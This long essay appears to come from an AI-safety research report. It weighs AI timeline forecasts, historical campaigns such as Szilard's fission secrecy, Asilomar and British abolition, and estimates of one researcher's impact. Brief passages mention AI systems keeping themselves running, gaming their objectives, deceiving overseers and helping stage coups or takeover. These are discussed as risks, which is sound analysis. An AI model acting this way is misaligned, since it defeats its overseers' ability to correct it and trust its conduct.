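### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. His median date was 2038 for transformative AI, meaning AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. But his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks experts disagree so much that nobody should plan around one date.

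In his view, governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI arriving early. People who already work on AI risk may instead neglect projects that take five years or more. He used to think there wasn't time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. Then he noticed that he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the risk that it comes too late.

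That estimate depends heavily on the date. One reader who replied to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automatic within two and a half years, and 50% within five. If that is the deadline, the book loses half its value instead of a fifth. This reader thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because the risk is greater if AI arrives early and partly because work done for that case is usually still useful if AI arrives late. Work done for the late case seems less likely to help if AI arrives early, since a training programme with its first graduates in 2032 does nothing about a danger in 2028.

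Another reader agreed with Ord about planning for a range of dates but doubted that the field was well prepared even for AI arriving early. He thought too many people were trying to solve alignment and too few were trying to gain time. He also thought people researching other problems hadn't asked how anyone would solve them if AI arrived soon. On this view, a group can spend a lot on short timelines without planning well for them.

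Ord also worries that the group could lose influence if AI arrives late. By 2035 different companies may be in the lead and different people in government, so favours done for today's leaders may no longer help. If the group has spent years predicting dates that passed without incident, people may stop listening to it. Cotton-Barratt saw the same danger in 2015, but thought the field could guard against it while still preparing for AI to arrive early.

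### How the forecasts moved

The survey Ord used in 2014 had a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the top researchers. AI Impacts has since run four surveys of its own. The latest took place in December 2024 but came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from a Hungarian business site. These are the years by which respondents thought there was an even chance:

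| Forecast | Even chance by | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Survey Ord cited in 2014 | 2040 | 26 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| Ord himself, 2026 | 2038 | 12 |

AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter test than rough equality. But when it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 2024 date was 2098 instead of 2042, and its researchers can't fully explain the gap. Only about a tenth of the people they invited replied, and staff at frontier developers were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

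Others expect AI much sooner. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected it by 2030. Many of them were junior AI professionals with views common in the safety community. In October 2026, 22.3% of the 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small and used a looser definition. More than half of the respondents thought AGI still needed a fundamental discovery.

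So many researchers still find the date from the 2014 survey reasonable. If they are right, Ord's advice was well timed. A decade of mostly groundwork would have ended in 2024, with 18 years left for specialist research before 2042. But if AI becomes dangerous in 2028, the same plan leaves only four years, and a group that followed it closely would have put off technical work for too long.

### What lasted

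In early 2017 there were no large language models, and researchers had not yet published the transformer, the design those models rely on. Anyone doing technical safety work before then had to guess what kind of AI they were trying to make safe.

Cotton-Barratt's example of research for the early case was the "value-loading problem", which is how to get human values into a machine. Language models learn a great deal about what people value from their training text, whereas in 2015 it was natural to imagine a machine that knew nothing about human values. Forethought thinks this learning makes it relatively easy to train the models to act on those values. Researchers still have to find out whether a system does so, but they no longer have to write the values down from scratch.

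Early researchers also couldn't plan for some later opportunities. Today's models often work through a problem in readable text before they answer, which lets people check their reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Ord called this an unexpected safety advantage when he spoke to Robert Wiblin in August 2026. In 2014, nobody could have studied how to preserve it. Christiano's work on human feedback did carry over to language models, but even he thinks he could have waited for larger models.

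Ideas that didn't depend on how AI was built have held up better. The argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep itself running applies to a language model as much as to the machines people imagined in 2014. The worry that a system will find ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted applies equally to both. But the early list of dangers had gaps. Forethought notes that until the last few years, nobody had publicly analysed in depth how AI could help somebody stage a coup, or how people might gradually lose power without a sudden takeover.

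Field building has the best record, at least on Ord's account. When he met Allan Dafoe around 2016, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want to hire them. Ord also often meets people working on the biggest risks who tell him his 2020 book *The Precipice* inspired them. That is encouraging, but he is much less likely to meet readers who went on to do something else. Institutions have been less durable than people. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, but Ord and Cotton-Barratt are still working on these questions.

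All of these judgements depend on what would have happened otherwise. Governments would surely have looked for AI advisers after ChatGPT even if Dafoe had chosen another subject. If the field had then started in 2023, and a good researcher takes five years to train, the first would have been ready in 2028. Dafoe would then have sped up the field by about seven years, which could matter a great deal if the important decisions come before 2028 but little if they come in 2045.

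Research that produced no useful results may also have done some good. Before founding Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of idealised reasoning machines. Little of that mathematics seems to bear directly on how companies train language models. If it brought people like him into the field, it had the kind of indirect value that Ord's exceptions were meant to cover. But he might have joined the field some other way, and someone who spent those years learning to train neural networks might have been more useful by 2026.

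Judging early work only by whether it turned out to be needed would be unfair. In the example with a 20% chance of early arrival, work aimed at the early case is better by a factor of 12.5, but there is an 80% chance that AI arrives late and the work looks like a waste. Cotton-Barratt thought this put people off, because few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look foolish afterwards. Dangerous AI didn't arrive by 2020, but whether it was a mistake to prepare for that in 2014 depends on how likely it seemed then and how few other people were preparing for it.

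## Have small groups changed the course of other dangerous or harmful practices?

It is too early to tell whether people prepared for dangerous AI in the right way, but historians have had time to debate the effects of some older campaigns. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep nuclear fission research secret from Hitler. In 1974 biologists asked each other to stop some of their experiments. In 1787 a dozen men in London set out to end the British slave trade. The physicists and biologists probably changed less than their admirers think. The London campaigners seem to have changed much more, but only after winning over a government with a powerful navy.

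### Szilard tries to keep a secret

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, wondered whether a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons. Those two could release four, and so on, in a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from it. They had some reason for doubt, because nobody had discovered fission yet and Szilard planned to start his search with the wrong elements, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explained to Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

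In January 1939 Leo Szilard heard that scientists had split the uranium atom. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

Only two teams were then looking for the neutrons that would make a chain reaction possible, one at Columbia and one in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in February that he might soon send a cable proposing secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French team assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

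Szilard and his friends then worked out a better scheme. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold off printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. By early April, Szilard's group had promises of support from Britain, from a rival group in Washington and from Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist visiting the United States, although Bohr doubted the scheme would work.

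Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They couldn't imagine every laboratory keeping such an unusual promise, and as far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had found the same neutrons. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

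On 22 April the French team reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read this and alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research. By then Szilard had changed almost nothing, since the French published much as they would have without him and the Columbia papers came out a few weeks late. If Joliot-Curie had agreed, the secret might have lasted some months longer, until a laboratory outside the pact did the experiment, and Germany already had physicists who understood why the experiment mattered.

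Szilard had more success in 1940, when he withheld a paper of his own on nuclear reactors and persuaded several colleagues to do the same. In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed secrecy at length with him, wrote to the editors of American journals as a member of a scientific committee. They agreed to let Breit's group see papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results, without any order from the government.

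The government would surely have imposed secrecy once the United States entered the war in December 1941. It might have done so sooner, because a new defence research agency took over the fission work during 1940. So Breit's system brought secrecy forward by eighteen months at most. The benefit depends on what German scientists would otherwise have read in that time.

### The graphite measurements

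A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish this. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague eventually took Szilard's side.

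In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested the best graphite he could get and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany concentrated on heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's result might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war, because the Germans would have seen that Bothe was mistaken.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. They recalculated the wartime measurements using modern data. Capture, in millibarns, expresses how readily the material absorbs neutrons. The last column gives the amount of boron, a strong absorber, that would have the same effect as all the impurities together:

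| Material | Capture (millibarns) | Impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American AGX graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American Speer graphite | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American AGOT graphite, made for the first reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

Impurities caused more than half of the neutron absorption in Bothe's graphite. He didn't know that, but another German physicist found the boron impurities a few months later. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurities and concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The Americans solved the problem with an unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and needed what coke it had for steel.

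The Germans would therefore have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon works, but not where to find any. Even the number would have been familiar, since Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3.0 millibarns in 1939, the same value Fermi measured. Publication could still have made Bothe suspect his sample sooner, while Germany had more time to look for a better one, but it probably would not have done much more.

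Whether Fermi's result could have influenced the German decision also depends on when the army made it. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, say the army chose heavy water in May 1940, which would have left almost no time for the result to affect the choice. But they also say the choice was based on Bothe's experiment, which Park and colleagues date to January 1941, so a later decision seems more likely.

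Breit's system came too late to protect a more useful secret. On 15 June 1940, just before it took effect, two physicists at Berkeley published a paper from which German scientists learned that a reactor would produce a new element, later called plutonium. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by about that time. But it never began one, its scientists didn't work out how a bomb would function, and nobody in government asked them to.

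In a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Katja Grace came to a similar judgement about Szilard's efforts. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that he probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

Secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British, American and German scientists had published nothing on fission for two years. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project, according to Linda Hall Library. But Soviet spies in Britain had been sending reports about the bomb since 1941, so Stalin didn't depend on Flyorov's guess.

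### The bomb Szilard helped to build

While trying to keep fission from Germany, Szilard also tried to interest the American government in it. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb made much difference. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee to coordinate research, but by 1941 American officials thought a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the current war. British scientists reported that year that the United States could build one. The committee's chairman didn't pass the report on, so a British visitor persuaded other officials in person. One of them, Vannevar Bush, took control of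 the research and pushed it towards production. Wellerstein thinks that without the letter, another part of the government would have formed a similar committee and the bomb would have arrived at about the same time.

Szilard's technical work may have mattered more. The Nuclear Museum credits him with the arrangement of uranium in the first reactor and with helping to identify boron as the problem in graphite. In January 1941 he suggested that boron was escaping when chemists burned graphite to test it, so their tests missed most of it. The manufacturer's physicist disagreed, but Szilard kept pressing. But other physicists found the pure coke from Pennsylvania, and Fermi's group would presumably have got a reactor working without Szilard, perhaps some months later.

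Getting the bomb a few months earlier or later would have mattered a great deal in 1945. The Americans first tested one in July, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. If Szilard sped up the project by even three months, his effect fell entirely on Japan, a country he hadn't been worried about, and the German bomb he feared did not exist. He tried to prevent the attack with a petition. People who believe the bombs saved lives by ending the war will think he did good by speeding up the project, while others will think he did great harm. Like the careful entrants in AI, he helped build a dangerous technology because he expected somebody worse to build it first, though his expectation was wrong.

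### The biologists' pause

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried about what would happen if they put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

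Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists with a few lawyers and officials, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. For the riskier ones, scientists would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

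The feared epidemics never came, and later evidence suggests that this was because the danger had been small all along, rather than because the precautions worked. The government began relaxing the rules within about three years, and scientists went on to do vastly more of these experiments without causing an outbreak. When researchers tested the risk by giving mice bacteria that carried DNA from a tumour virus, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The pause therefore probably prevented few illnesses, though that doesn't make it unreasonable, since nobody had those results in 1974.

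Without Berg's letter, somebody else would probably have called for rules. In 1973, scientists at another conference had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Politicians also acted. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of this research at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and members of Congress proposed several laws the next year. The biologists may therefore have affected who wrote the rules more than whether there were any.

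Writers disagree about whether that was good. Berg has argued that by acting early and in public, the scientists earned enough trust to continue valuable work. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright object that the scientists treated a political question as a matter of laboratory safety, which left the decision to them. The narrow focus has also caused practical problems. An organiser of discussions at a later Asilomar meeting writes in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 approach equated safety with containment. That is little help with crops or microbes intended for release.

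The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting, but their government had already begun a secret programme that used the new methods to make weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, described work on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax. The Asilomar rules dealt with accidents by people who wanted to be safe. The Soviet Union ran its programme despite having signed a treaty banning such weapons, so a voluntary agreement among biologists would hardly have stopped it.

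### Twelve men against the slave trade

The committee that first met in London in May 1787 had twelve members, nine of them Quakers. They decided to attack the slave trade rather than slavery itself. Many abolitionists hoped slavery would decline on its own once the supply of captives stopped.

One member, Thomas Clarkson, travelled around the ports collecting evidence. The campaigners distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Local groups sent petitions to Parliament, and households boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution stalled the campaign in the 1790s, but Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire.

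In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and because Britons increasingly favoured free markets after American independence. If he was right, the abolition campaigners at most hastened the end of a system that was already failing.

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable and growing when Britain banned the slave trade. Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that research in the 1970s disproved Williams's claim about falling profits, but that his argument about free-market ideas lasted longer. Brown, the leading historian of the abolition movement's origins, agrees in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the campaign began when the trade was at its height. He also told 80,000 Hours that he knows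 of no slaveholding society that decided it had had enough of slavery.

Drescher's evidence removes one reason to think slavery would have ended anyway, but it doesn't show that Britain needed these particular campaigners. According to the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues in his 2022 book that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. He relies heavily on Brown, who calls abolition "very unlikely" and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

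But Wyman-McCarthy points out that MacAskill emphasises what activists chose to do, while Brown emphasises the historical circumstances. Many Britons had long felt that slavery was wrong without doing anything about it. During the American Revolution, each side blamed the other for slavery, which turned a private discomfort into a political issue. Afterwards Quakers, evangelicals and reformers of the empire each found that opposing the slave trade also helped their own causes. Brown thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, but he adds that nobody can know. So abolition could have depended on the American Revolution even if the members of the London committee were replaceable.

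Someone else would probably have started a national campaign in Britain within a few years. British Quakers had petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, several northern American states had begun to end slavery before 1787, and Denmark decided in 1792 to stop its own slave trade.

Starting a few years later might have been too late. The committee had about five years to build a movement before the reaction to the French Revolution made reform look dangerous. A group that started in 1792 might have got nowhere until the wars with France ended in 1815. British ships were carrying nearly 40,000 captives a year in the 1790s, so each year of delay would have been terrible even if Parliament had eventually passed the same law. Britain would also have come out of the wars as the strongest naval power while still trading in slaves, instead of using that power to press other countries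 to stop. British pressure clearly mattered in places such as Brazil, though Brown goes too far in claiming that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, since Haiti and some northern US states did. Any account of a later start is a guess, but this one shows how a head start of a few years could have had permanent effects.

Ending slavery also depended on people outside the London committee. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticizes MacAskill for crediting moral change instead of revolution, war and buying off slaveowners. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by defeating several armies. A large revolt in Jamaica shortly before the 1833 law made slavery look harder to maintain, and Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation. The London committee may deserve much of the credit for the 1807 ban on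 the slave trade, but it deserves a smaller share for the later abolition of slavery.

### How many people had to agree

In each case somebody was ready to carry on with what the group wanted to stop, but the groups faced very different obstacles:

| Campaign | Who had to agree | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Every laboratory able to do the experiment | Joliot-Curie's team, within weeks |
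| Fission secrecy, 1940 | American journal editors and a few physicists | Foreign laboratories, within about a year |
| Pause in DNA research, 1974 | Most molecular biologists, then the agency that funded them | Any good laboratory, within months; secret weapons programmes at once |
| British slave trade, 1787–1807 | A majority in Parliament | Foreign slave ships, almost at once |

The number of people a group had to persuade doesn't predict whether it succeeded. Szilard's 1939 plan to hold back physics results needed the consent of only a handful of laboratories, but one refusal was enough to ruin it. The abolitionists had to persuade hundreds of politicians, but their law could pass even if many voted against it. Szilard's second attempt worked better partly because a few editors at a single journal could hold back nearly all important American physics papers.

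The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* similarly found that private groups are more likely to restrain themselves when the risk is easy to see, the field is small, and the government looks ready to step in. Support from journals and respected scientists also helps. Szilard's field was small in 1939, but he lacked Fermi's open support, and no government was threatening to act.

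Britain's 1807 law against the slave trade didn't stop foreigners. Portuguese, Spanish and Brazilian traders went on carrying captives across the Atlantic for more than half a century, and Britain had to use treaties, bribes and warships against them. If one country passed a law on AI, rivals abroad would likewise carry on unless somebody could persuade or force them to stop. Those rivals might also catch up in much less time than the abolitionists took to win their first vote.

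### The groups nobody studies

We know about these campaigns partly because they seem to have worked. Suppose a hundred small groups each try to change a dangerous practice and five succeed. If historians write about all five successes but only five of the failures, half of the groups they write about will have succeeded, although the success rate among all the groups was one in twenty.

People looking for lessons about AI make this worse by choosing cases that already have a reputation for success. Grace picked Szilard and Asilomar for that reason, to check whether the familiar stories were true. That is a good way to find out what happened in those two cases, but it can't tell us how often such efforts succeed. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on her Asilomar study says that she interviewed Berg and David Baltimore, another of the organisers. They knew a great deal about the meeting, but organisers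 also tend to think their own events mattered.

The Center on Long-Term Risk found only six cases of self-restraint that seemed somewhat similar to AI, and described such cases as rare. Many failed attempts may have left no record. Some successes could be missing too, because a group that quietly persuades everyone to drop a dangerous idea may also leave no record.

Good storytelling also distorts the cases we have. Wellerstein says writers like to put Szilard at the centre because he is fun to write about, and leave out his many wrong ideas. He suggests a visionary may just be a crank who later turns out to be right. MacAskill keeps a picture on his desk of Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker whom people mocked for his theatrical protests against slavery. Lay is inspiring because his cause won. People who protested just as stubbornly about dangers that weren't real aren't remembered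 in the same way.

One way to reduce the problem is to count everything a person tried. Szilard's patent didn't keep the chain reaction secret or interest the military. British physicists ignored his first plan for secrecy, and Joliot-Curie blocked the second. The letter to Roosevelt probably changed little, and the petition didn't prevent the bombing of Hiroshima. The censorship of 1940 worked, though it may not have affected the war. That is one clear success in six attempts, by a man who understood the danger earlier than almost anyone. Even this count probably overstates other people's chances, because hardly anybody would have kept Szilard's letters if uranium hadn't split.

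## How large is the difference, in numbers?

History offers too few cases to give a success rate for small groups, so anyone who wants a number for AI safety has to build it from guesses. Most estimates combine three of them:

**impact per person = risk without the group × share of that risk the group removes ÷ people in the group**

Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI would be 20% without the group, and its 1,000 members can halve it. Together they lower the risk by ten percentage points, an average of 1 in 10,000 per member. With 8 billion people alive, each member saves 800,000 lives in expectation.

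Nobody has measured the first two numbers, and changes to them that look small can have enormous effects on the result. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026), a post on LessWrong, gives a cautious estimate and a middle one. In the cautious estimate, the field prevents one ten-thousandth of the expected loss of life and 10,000 researchers share the credit, so each saves 830 years of life. In the middle estimate, the field prevents one-fortieth of the loss and 2,500 researchers share the credit, so each saves 5 million years. The middle estimate is about 6,000 times the cautious one. The number of researchers accounts for a factor of 4, the years of life at stake for a factor of 6, and the guess about how much the field can prevent for the remaining factor of 250.

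### Dividing by headcount

These figures are all averages, and so is an estimate posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. It assumed the alignment field had a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided this by the number of people expected to work in the field. A reader objected that this isn't the effect of adding one more person, because 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 people have.

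The reader suggested spreading the benefit over doublings of the field's total effort. Suppose each doubling removes one percentage point of risk, and take headcount as a stand-in for effort. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 then removes one point, and the 1,001st person supplies a small fraction of that doubling:

**0.01 × log₂(1,001 ÷ 1,000) = 0.01 × 0.00144 = 0.0000144,**

or about 1.4 in 100,000. By the same rule, growing from one person to 1,000 took almost ten doublings and removed almost ten points, which is an average of 10 in 100,000 each. The newcomer therefore adds about a seventh of the average.

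The objection is right, but the repair only helps with the marginal effect. We can't use it to estimate what would happen if the group didn't exist, because repeatedly halving 1,000 never gets to zero. The total also depends on an arbitrary choice of where to start counting. If we start from ten people instead of one, the group has removed 6.6 points instead of ten.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, another forum post, tries three different assumptions. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe.

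| Assumption | Microdooms averted by one person |
|---|---|
| Each doubling helps equally, and 100,000 people would remove 20 points | 49 |
| The present 350 people remove ten points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |
| Growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes ten points at a steady rate | 10 |

The post concludes that one more career averts at least one microdoom on every model. But all the models assume that the field removes, or could remove, ten or twenty percentage points of risk, so their agreement is weak evidence. The field has also grown, and using 1,100 people instead of 350 lowers the first model's estimate from 49 microdooms to about 16.

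The second model still gives an average. If a few people do most of the good, the expected impact of a recruit who doesn't know how able she is equals that average, but she will probably do only about a ninth as much.

### Which guess matters most?

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania used the doubling rule to choose between AI safety and earning money to give away. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), each doubling removes 5% of whatever risk there is, so a newcomer's effect depends on the size of the risk. The table applies that rule to a field of 1,100 people, using risk estimates that the student considered and one that the student got wrong at first:

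| Whose estimate | Risk from AI | One more person removes (in a million) | Present lives, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 0.38% | 0.26 | 2,000 |
| Specialists in the same forecasting tournament | 3% | 2.0 | 16,000 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 3.4 | 27,000 |
| AI researchers, mean | 9% | 6.1 | 48,000 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, in 2022 | 25% | 17 | 134,000 |

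These forecasts already include the effect of the group's work, so they are a suitable baseline for one more person but not for the group as a whole. The earlier assumption was that each doubling removes one point of risk whatever the total, which obscures how much the total matters. That assumption also can't hold for someone who agrees with the superforecasters, because they put the total risk below one point.

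The student's own calculation has many more steps. The career lasts only 3.6 years before human-level AI arrives, and a new graduate does 30% as much research as the average person in the field. The student then guesses that 30% of this work wouldn't have happened otherwise, and counts 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. The result is $13.6 million worth of donations to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply. To match it, the student would have to give about $5 million a year until human-level AI arrived. (The rounded inputs in the post multiply out to about half of the $13.6 million, so the student's spreadsheet may include something that the post doesn't describe.)

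The calculation used a risk of 0.75%, which the student attributed to Samotsvety. A member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. Correcting that one input would multiply the answer by 33. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources, then warned that other figures were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. An error this large is easy to miss because nobody can check the answer against observed results. If a charity's estimate of lives saved by mosquito nets were wrong by a factor of 33, people could eventually tell from the number of malaria deaths.

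The guess about replaceability is no better supported. The student notes that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field is growing only 1.25-fold. The student takes this as a sign that good recruits are hard to replace. But the gap could also mean that there are too few jobs for the people who apply, in which case a newcomer would be easier to replace.

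Counting future people can affect the result more than any other factor. Counting 90 billion people instead of 8 billion multiplies it by 11. One reader of the post on microdooms used a figure of 10³⁶ people who might one day live in our galaxy, and calculated that each second of a typical researcher's time would be worth about 10²² lives. He gave this as a reason to distrust such calculations. Another reader cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take such estimates literally even when they are unbiased. The reader added that if this is a problem for health charities, which can check their results, it must be worse for AI safety.

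None of these inputs, however large, can turn a benefit into a harm. One reader of the student's post thought the possibility of harm was its biggest omission. He believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell, as critics also say of RLHF. He advised against starting a career in the field without a theory of why earlier work did harm. The student suggested allowing a 10% chance that safety research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which leaves 80% of the benefit (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). Another reader reported that the default settings in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, include a 96.4% chance that a small AI alignment project has no effect, and a 30% chance that any effect it does have is bad.

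Now suppose the 1,001st person has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm. Her expected contribution is

**(0.55 − 0.45) × 0.0000144 = 0.00000144,**

a tenth of the earlier figure. If the chance of helping drops by another five percentage points, she contributes nothing, and below that she makes things worse. She would therefore learn more by finding out which kinds of research backfire than by working out whether the risk is 3% or 5%.

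### How the group might avert a catastrophe

The doubling rule assumes a reduction without explaining how anyone would achieve it. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study published by FAR.AI, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and to say what the community had done.

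| Route | Experts who raised it | Experts who objected or were unenthusiastic |
|---|---|---|
| Technical solutions | 8 | |
| Regulation | 7 | 2 |
| Spreading a safety mindset among AI developers | 6 | |
| A more fundamental science of AI | 4 | |
| Slowing or pausing development | 3 | 1 |

Some experts named more than one route, and those who didn't mention a route may still support it. Everyone in the sample was at least somewhat convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody from MIRI was available, though several interviewees criticised it. The question was also conditional on success, so we can't use the answers to estimate how likely success is.

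The routes seem to depend on each other. Five of the eight who favoured technical solutions meant thorough safety tests for the most capable models. Companies could use such tests voluntarily, but regulators would need them to enforce a rule that a model must pass before release. A researcher who invents a good test and somebody who gets the law passed might each achieve little without the other, in which case their counterfactual impacts can't simply be added together.

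A few answers were claims about what would have happened without the group. Jamie Bernardi thought worries about AI takeover had led to a kind of testing that safety standards wouldn't otherwise have included. Gleave thought the community's value came from noticing problems before the evidence was obvious to everyone. If he is right, the group matters most for dangers that give little warning, since developers would notice the others anyway.

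The interviews also give some reason to doubt that returns are steady. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering neural networks), with six people in favour and two against. Neel Nanda, who works on it, put it in the "big if true" category. Evan Hubinger thought that only interpretability could completely rule out deception by an AI system. If so, a method that is nine-tenths finished might remove hardly any risk, while finishing it might remove a great deal, so we shouldn't expect the risk to fall smoothly as the field grows. A doubling rule, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, can still be a reasonable summary of our ignorance, because we don't know how much work the last tenth needs.

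### Is a dangerous future worth less?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues that reducing existential risk may be less valuable when the risk is high, whereas people who think the risk is high usually conclude that reducing it is especially valuable. He develops the argument in *High risk, low reward*, using a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

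Suppose every century of human life is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

**v × (1 − r) ÷ r.**

At a risk of 20% per century, we can expect four more centuries' worth of value. At 2%, we can expect 49. Now suppose that somebody lowers the risk by one percentage point, but only for the present century:

| Risk in every century | Expected centuries | With one point less risk this century | Gain |
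|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4.05 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 49 | 49.5 | 0.5 |

Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten times as much in the safer world, because in the dangerous one humanity will probably die out within a few more centuries even if it survives this one. If we instead cut this century's risk by a tenth of its size, the gain is a tenth of a century in both worlds. Even removing this century's risk completely gains only one century.

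Later centuries may be better than ours, with more people or happier ones. That would raise the value of survival, especially for optimists, who think the risk is low. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century when the risk is 20%, and 495 times when it is 2%.

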